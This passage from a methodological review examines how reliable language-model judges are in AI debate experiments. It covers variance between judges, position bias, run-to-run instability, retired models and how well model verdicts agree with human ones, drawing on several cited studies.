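These advantages matter for some purposes. A researcher who wants to know whether a new prompt makes debaters more persuasive to GPT-4-Turbo can find out by the next morning from a few hundred verdicts. But the small error bars can mislead when the question is about judges in general.

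### Thousands of verdicts from one judge

A large total also doesn't show how many verdicts each comparison uses. Carro's 75,000 decisions cover more than 40 experiments, all based on 100 pairs of statements on ten topics. The published percentages imply that, after debate, GPT-5.2 gave 198 verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 190. Each model judged most pairs twice, once for each order of the debaters.

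More verdicts would give a more precise measure of how GPT-5.2 judges these debates, but they would still come from one judge. It would be like asking one person to judge 198 debates and reporting the result as how people in general judge. Carro's team avoided this problem by testing several models. The next table shows the models' accuracy when they were not told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change |
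|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 points |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 began within half a point of each other and ended 11.5 points apart. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, even if we count only 100 independent verdicts from each model (p ≈ 0.03). A team would have reported that debate helps model judges if it had tested only GPT-5.2, but would have suspected that debate harms them if it had tested only Claude Sonnet 4.

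To generalise to other models, we have to treat each model as one observation. If we exclude Gemma, a much smaller model, the changes for the other five average almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The 95% interval for the average change among models like these is about −6 to +6 points. Collecting another 75,000 verdicts from the same five models would barely narrow it.

Expanding a panel of judges from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven brought no significant gain under any voting rule, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Discussion among seven judges drawn from several models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while among seven copies of one model accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so we can't be sure the mixture of models caused the improvement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does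 the Measurement* (2026), which tested model juries on other tasks, also found only small gains when judges' errors were correlated.

### Swapping the speakers

A model can judge a pair in both orders, which is useful because order often affects its verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on pairs of answers and measured how far each one's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge can be consistent and still have this bias. Two of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts each time they repeated a test but favoured one position by more than 12 points.

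A judge with little average position bias can still change many verdicts when the speakers swap places. If it changes 20% of its verdicts, favouring the first speaker in half of those cases and the second speaker in the other half, its average bias is zero. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found this kind of instability in a task close to debate, where models read legal arguments from two parties. Reversing the order of the arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model, and a consistent preference for one position explained only part of this.

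Running both orders cancels the steady preference and exposes the other reversals. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four model judges agreed with the reference answer in 60–69% of cases where order made no difference, and in 47–51% of cases where it did. A reversal strongly suggests that the judge is guessing, so researchers can set those cases aside, though this may improve accuracy only modestly. For example, if a fifth of verdicts reverse, and accuracy is 65% for the stable ones and 50% for the rest, dropping the reversals raises accuracy from 62% to 65%.

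Better models reverse less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports this pattern across eight judges, though none of them was immune.

People can't judge the same debate afresh in the opposite order, so human studies have to randomise the order between judges. Khan's human judges showed little position bias when they read a debate. Liu and colleagues reported a large order effect in people, but it may partly reflect the four stories in their study, as discussed earlier.

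### New wording, repeated runs and retired models

Fixing a model's settings makes its verdicts repeatable only if small changes to those settings, such as rewording the instructions, have little effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and then paraphrased the grading instructions for 11 of them. The ranking of models from harshest to most lenient hardly changed with Portuguese instructions, but with English instructions, roughly 12 of the 55 pairs of models swapped places.

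Prompt wording has had large effects in debate too. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, accuracy after debate rose from 69.8% to 77.3%, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew those details. Changing the prompt, which has no equivalent in a human study, mattered almost as much as the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy with human judges.

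A model judge can give different verdicts on the same answers under identical instructions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same pairs of answers, using the setting meant to make a model's output predictable. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its usual verdict 0.13% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 9.7% of the time. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 40%, counting only the comparisons where its verdict varied.

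This noise mostly averages out. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same leading group of models in every run, and the number of test questions limited the precision of the ranking. A debate study with 100 questions is limited in the same way whether its judge is a person or a model.

Repeating a model's judgment and taking a majority vote removes the noise, but it may take many runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict a model would give over 50 runs. That verdict can still be wrong. When GPT-4-Turbo judged debates for Khan's team, taking three votes raised accuracy by four points, and further votes added nothing. In consultancies, voting lowered accuracy slightly.

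Models can also become unavailable. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the provider withdrew the older one during the study. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. Carro's team used Claude Sonnet 4 for most of its experiments with model judges. Newer versions aren't reliable substitutes, since all five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the grades, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

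A new team can recruit people similar to Khan's 21 judges from the same platform and estimate the same average, even though it can't rehire the original judges in the state they were in. When a model judge is retired, there is no similar population to sample, so researchers should save its complete responses and test at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

### Can models stand in for people?

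Early evidence suggested that model judges could not stand in for human judges. The best model judge in Khan et al. was right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, while human judges were right in 88% and 78%. Because the model trailed people by 12 points in debate but 24 in consultancy, a study with only model judges would have estimated debate's advantage at 22 points instead of 10.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate with model judges on a wider range of tasks. Carro and colleagues summarise its results as showing that debate offered little over asking the judge directly when debaters had no hidden information, and that it could do harm when the judge was far weaker than the debaters or was the same model. This fits reasonably well with the finding by Elasky and colleagues (2026) that debate helps only when the debaters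 are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some early weaknesses of model judges have faded. Khan's team had to impose strict word limits because GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between argument length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, including models from 2026. In Rahman's experiment, models with human personas outscored the human judges, who were right in 70.1% of debates.

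A higher score doesn't show that model judges weighed the arguments better than people did, because the models may have already known the answers. In Carro's experiment, people in the debate condition began at 41.3% accuracy and GPT-5.2 began at 84.8%, so GPT-5.2 could gain at most about 15 percentage points. People gained more points (16.3 versus 5.6), but debate eliminated a larger share of GPT-5.2's initial errors (a net 11 of 30, or 37%) than of people's (a net 15 of 54, or 28%). Neither measure is obviously the right one, and the paper's conclusion that people benefit more than models depends partly on which is used.

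Carro's team also tried to match the models' starting points to people's by instructing the models to hold false beliefs. Among people who held a false belief, accuracy rose from 20% before the debate to 44% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The models may only have been playing the assigned role, so this is weak evidence about how they would treat beliefs of their own, though it is good evidence that models instructed this way don't predict what people will do.

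Model judges rated Claude 2.1 a much stronger debater than GPT-3.5, with an expected win rate of about 69% in debates between the two, yet Khan's human judges did about equally well with either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, three model judges agreed with each other more than three human annotators did, but each model's judgments correlated only weakly with the human consensus. The models and humans still ranked the three tested systems in the same order. A model judge might therefore identify the better protocol even if it predicts individual human verdicts poorly.

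Rahman's team measured agreement directly by giving model judges the same claims and protocols as their human participants. After debate, the persona-prompted models agreed with people 66% of the time. Judges with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes would have agreed 61% of the time. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people in 68% of debates but only 52% of consultancies, so it was a worse proxy for people in consultancy than in debate, which could distort a comparison of the two protocols.

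These figures also show that a model can save little human effort. Researchers could have a model judge every transcript and people judge a random sample, then use the sample to correct the model's average. If *r* is the correlation between human and model correctness, this reduces the number of human judgments needed by a fraction of at most *r*². Rahman's accuracies and agreement rates imply an *r* of about 0.13 for models with personas and 0.24 for GPT-4o without one. A study that would otherwise need 500 human judgments could therefore save at most about 2% or 6% of them, or roughly 10 or 30. Saving half would require an *r* of about 0.7. If people and the model were each right 70% of the time, they would have to agree in 87% of sessions to reach that correlation.
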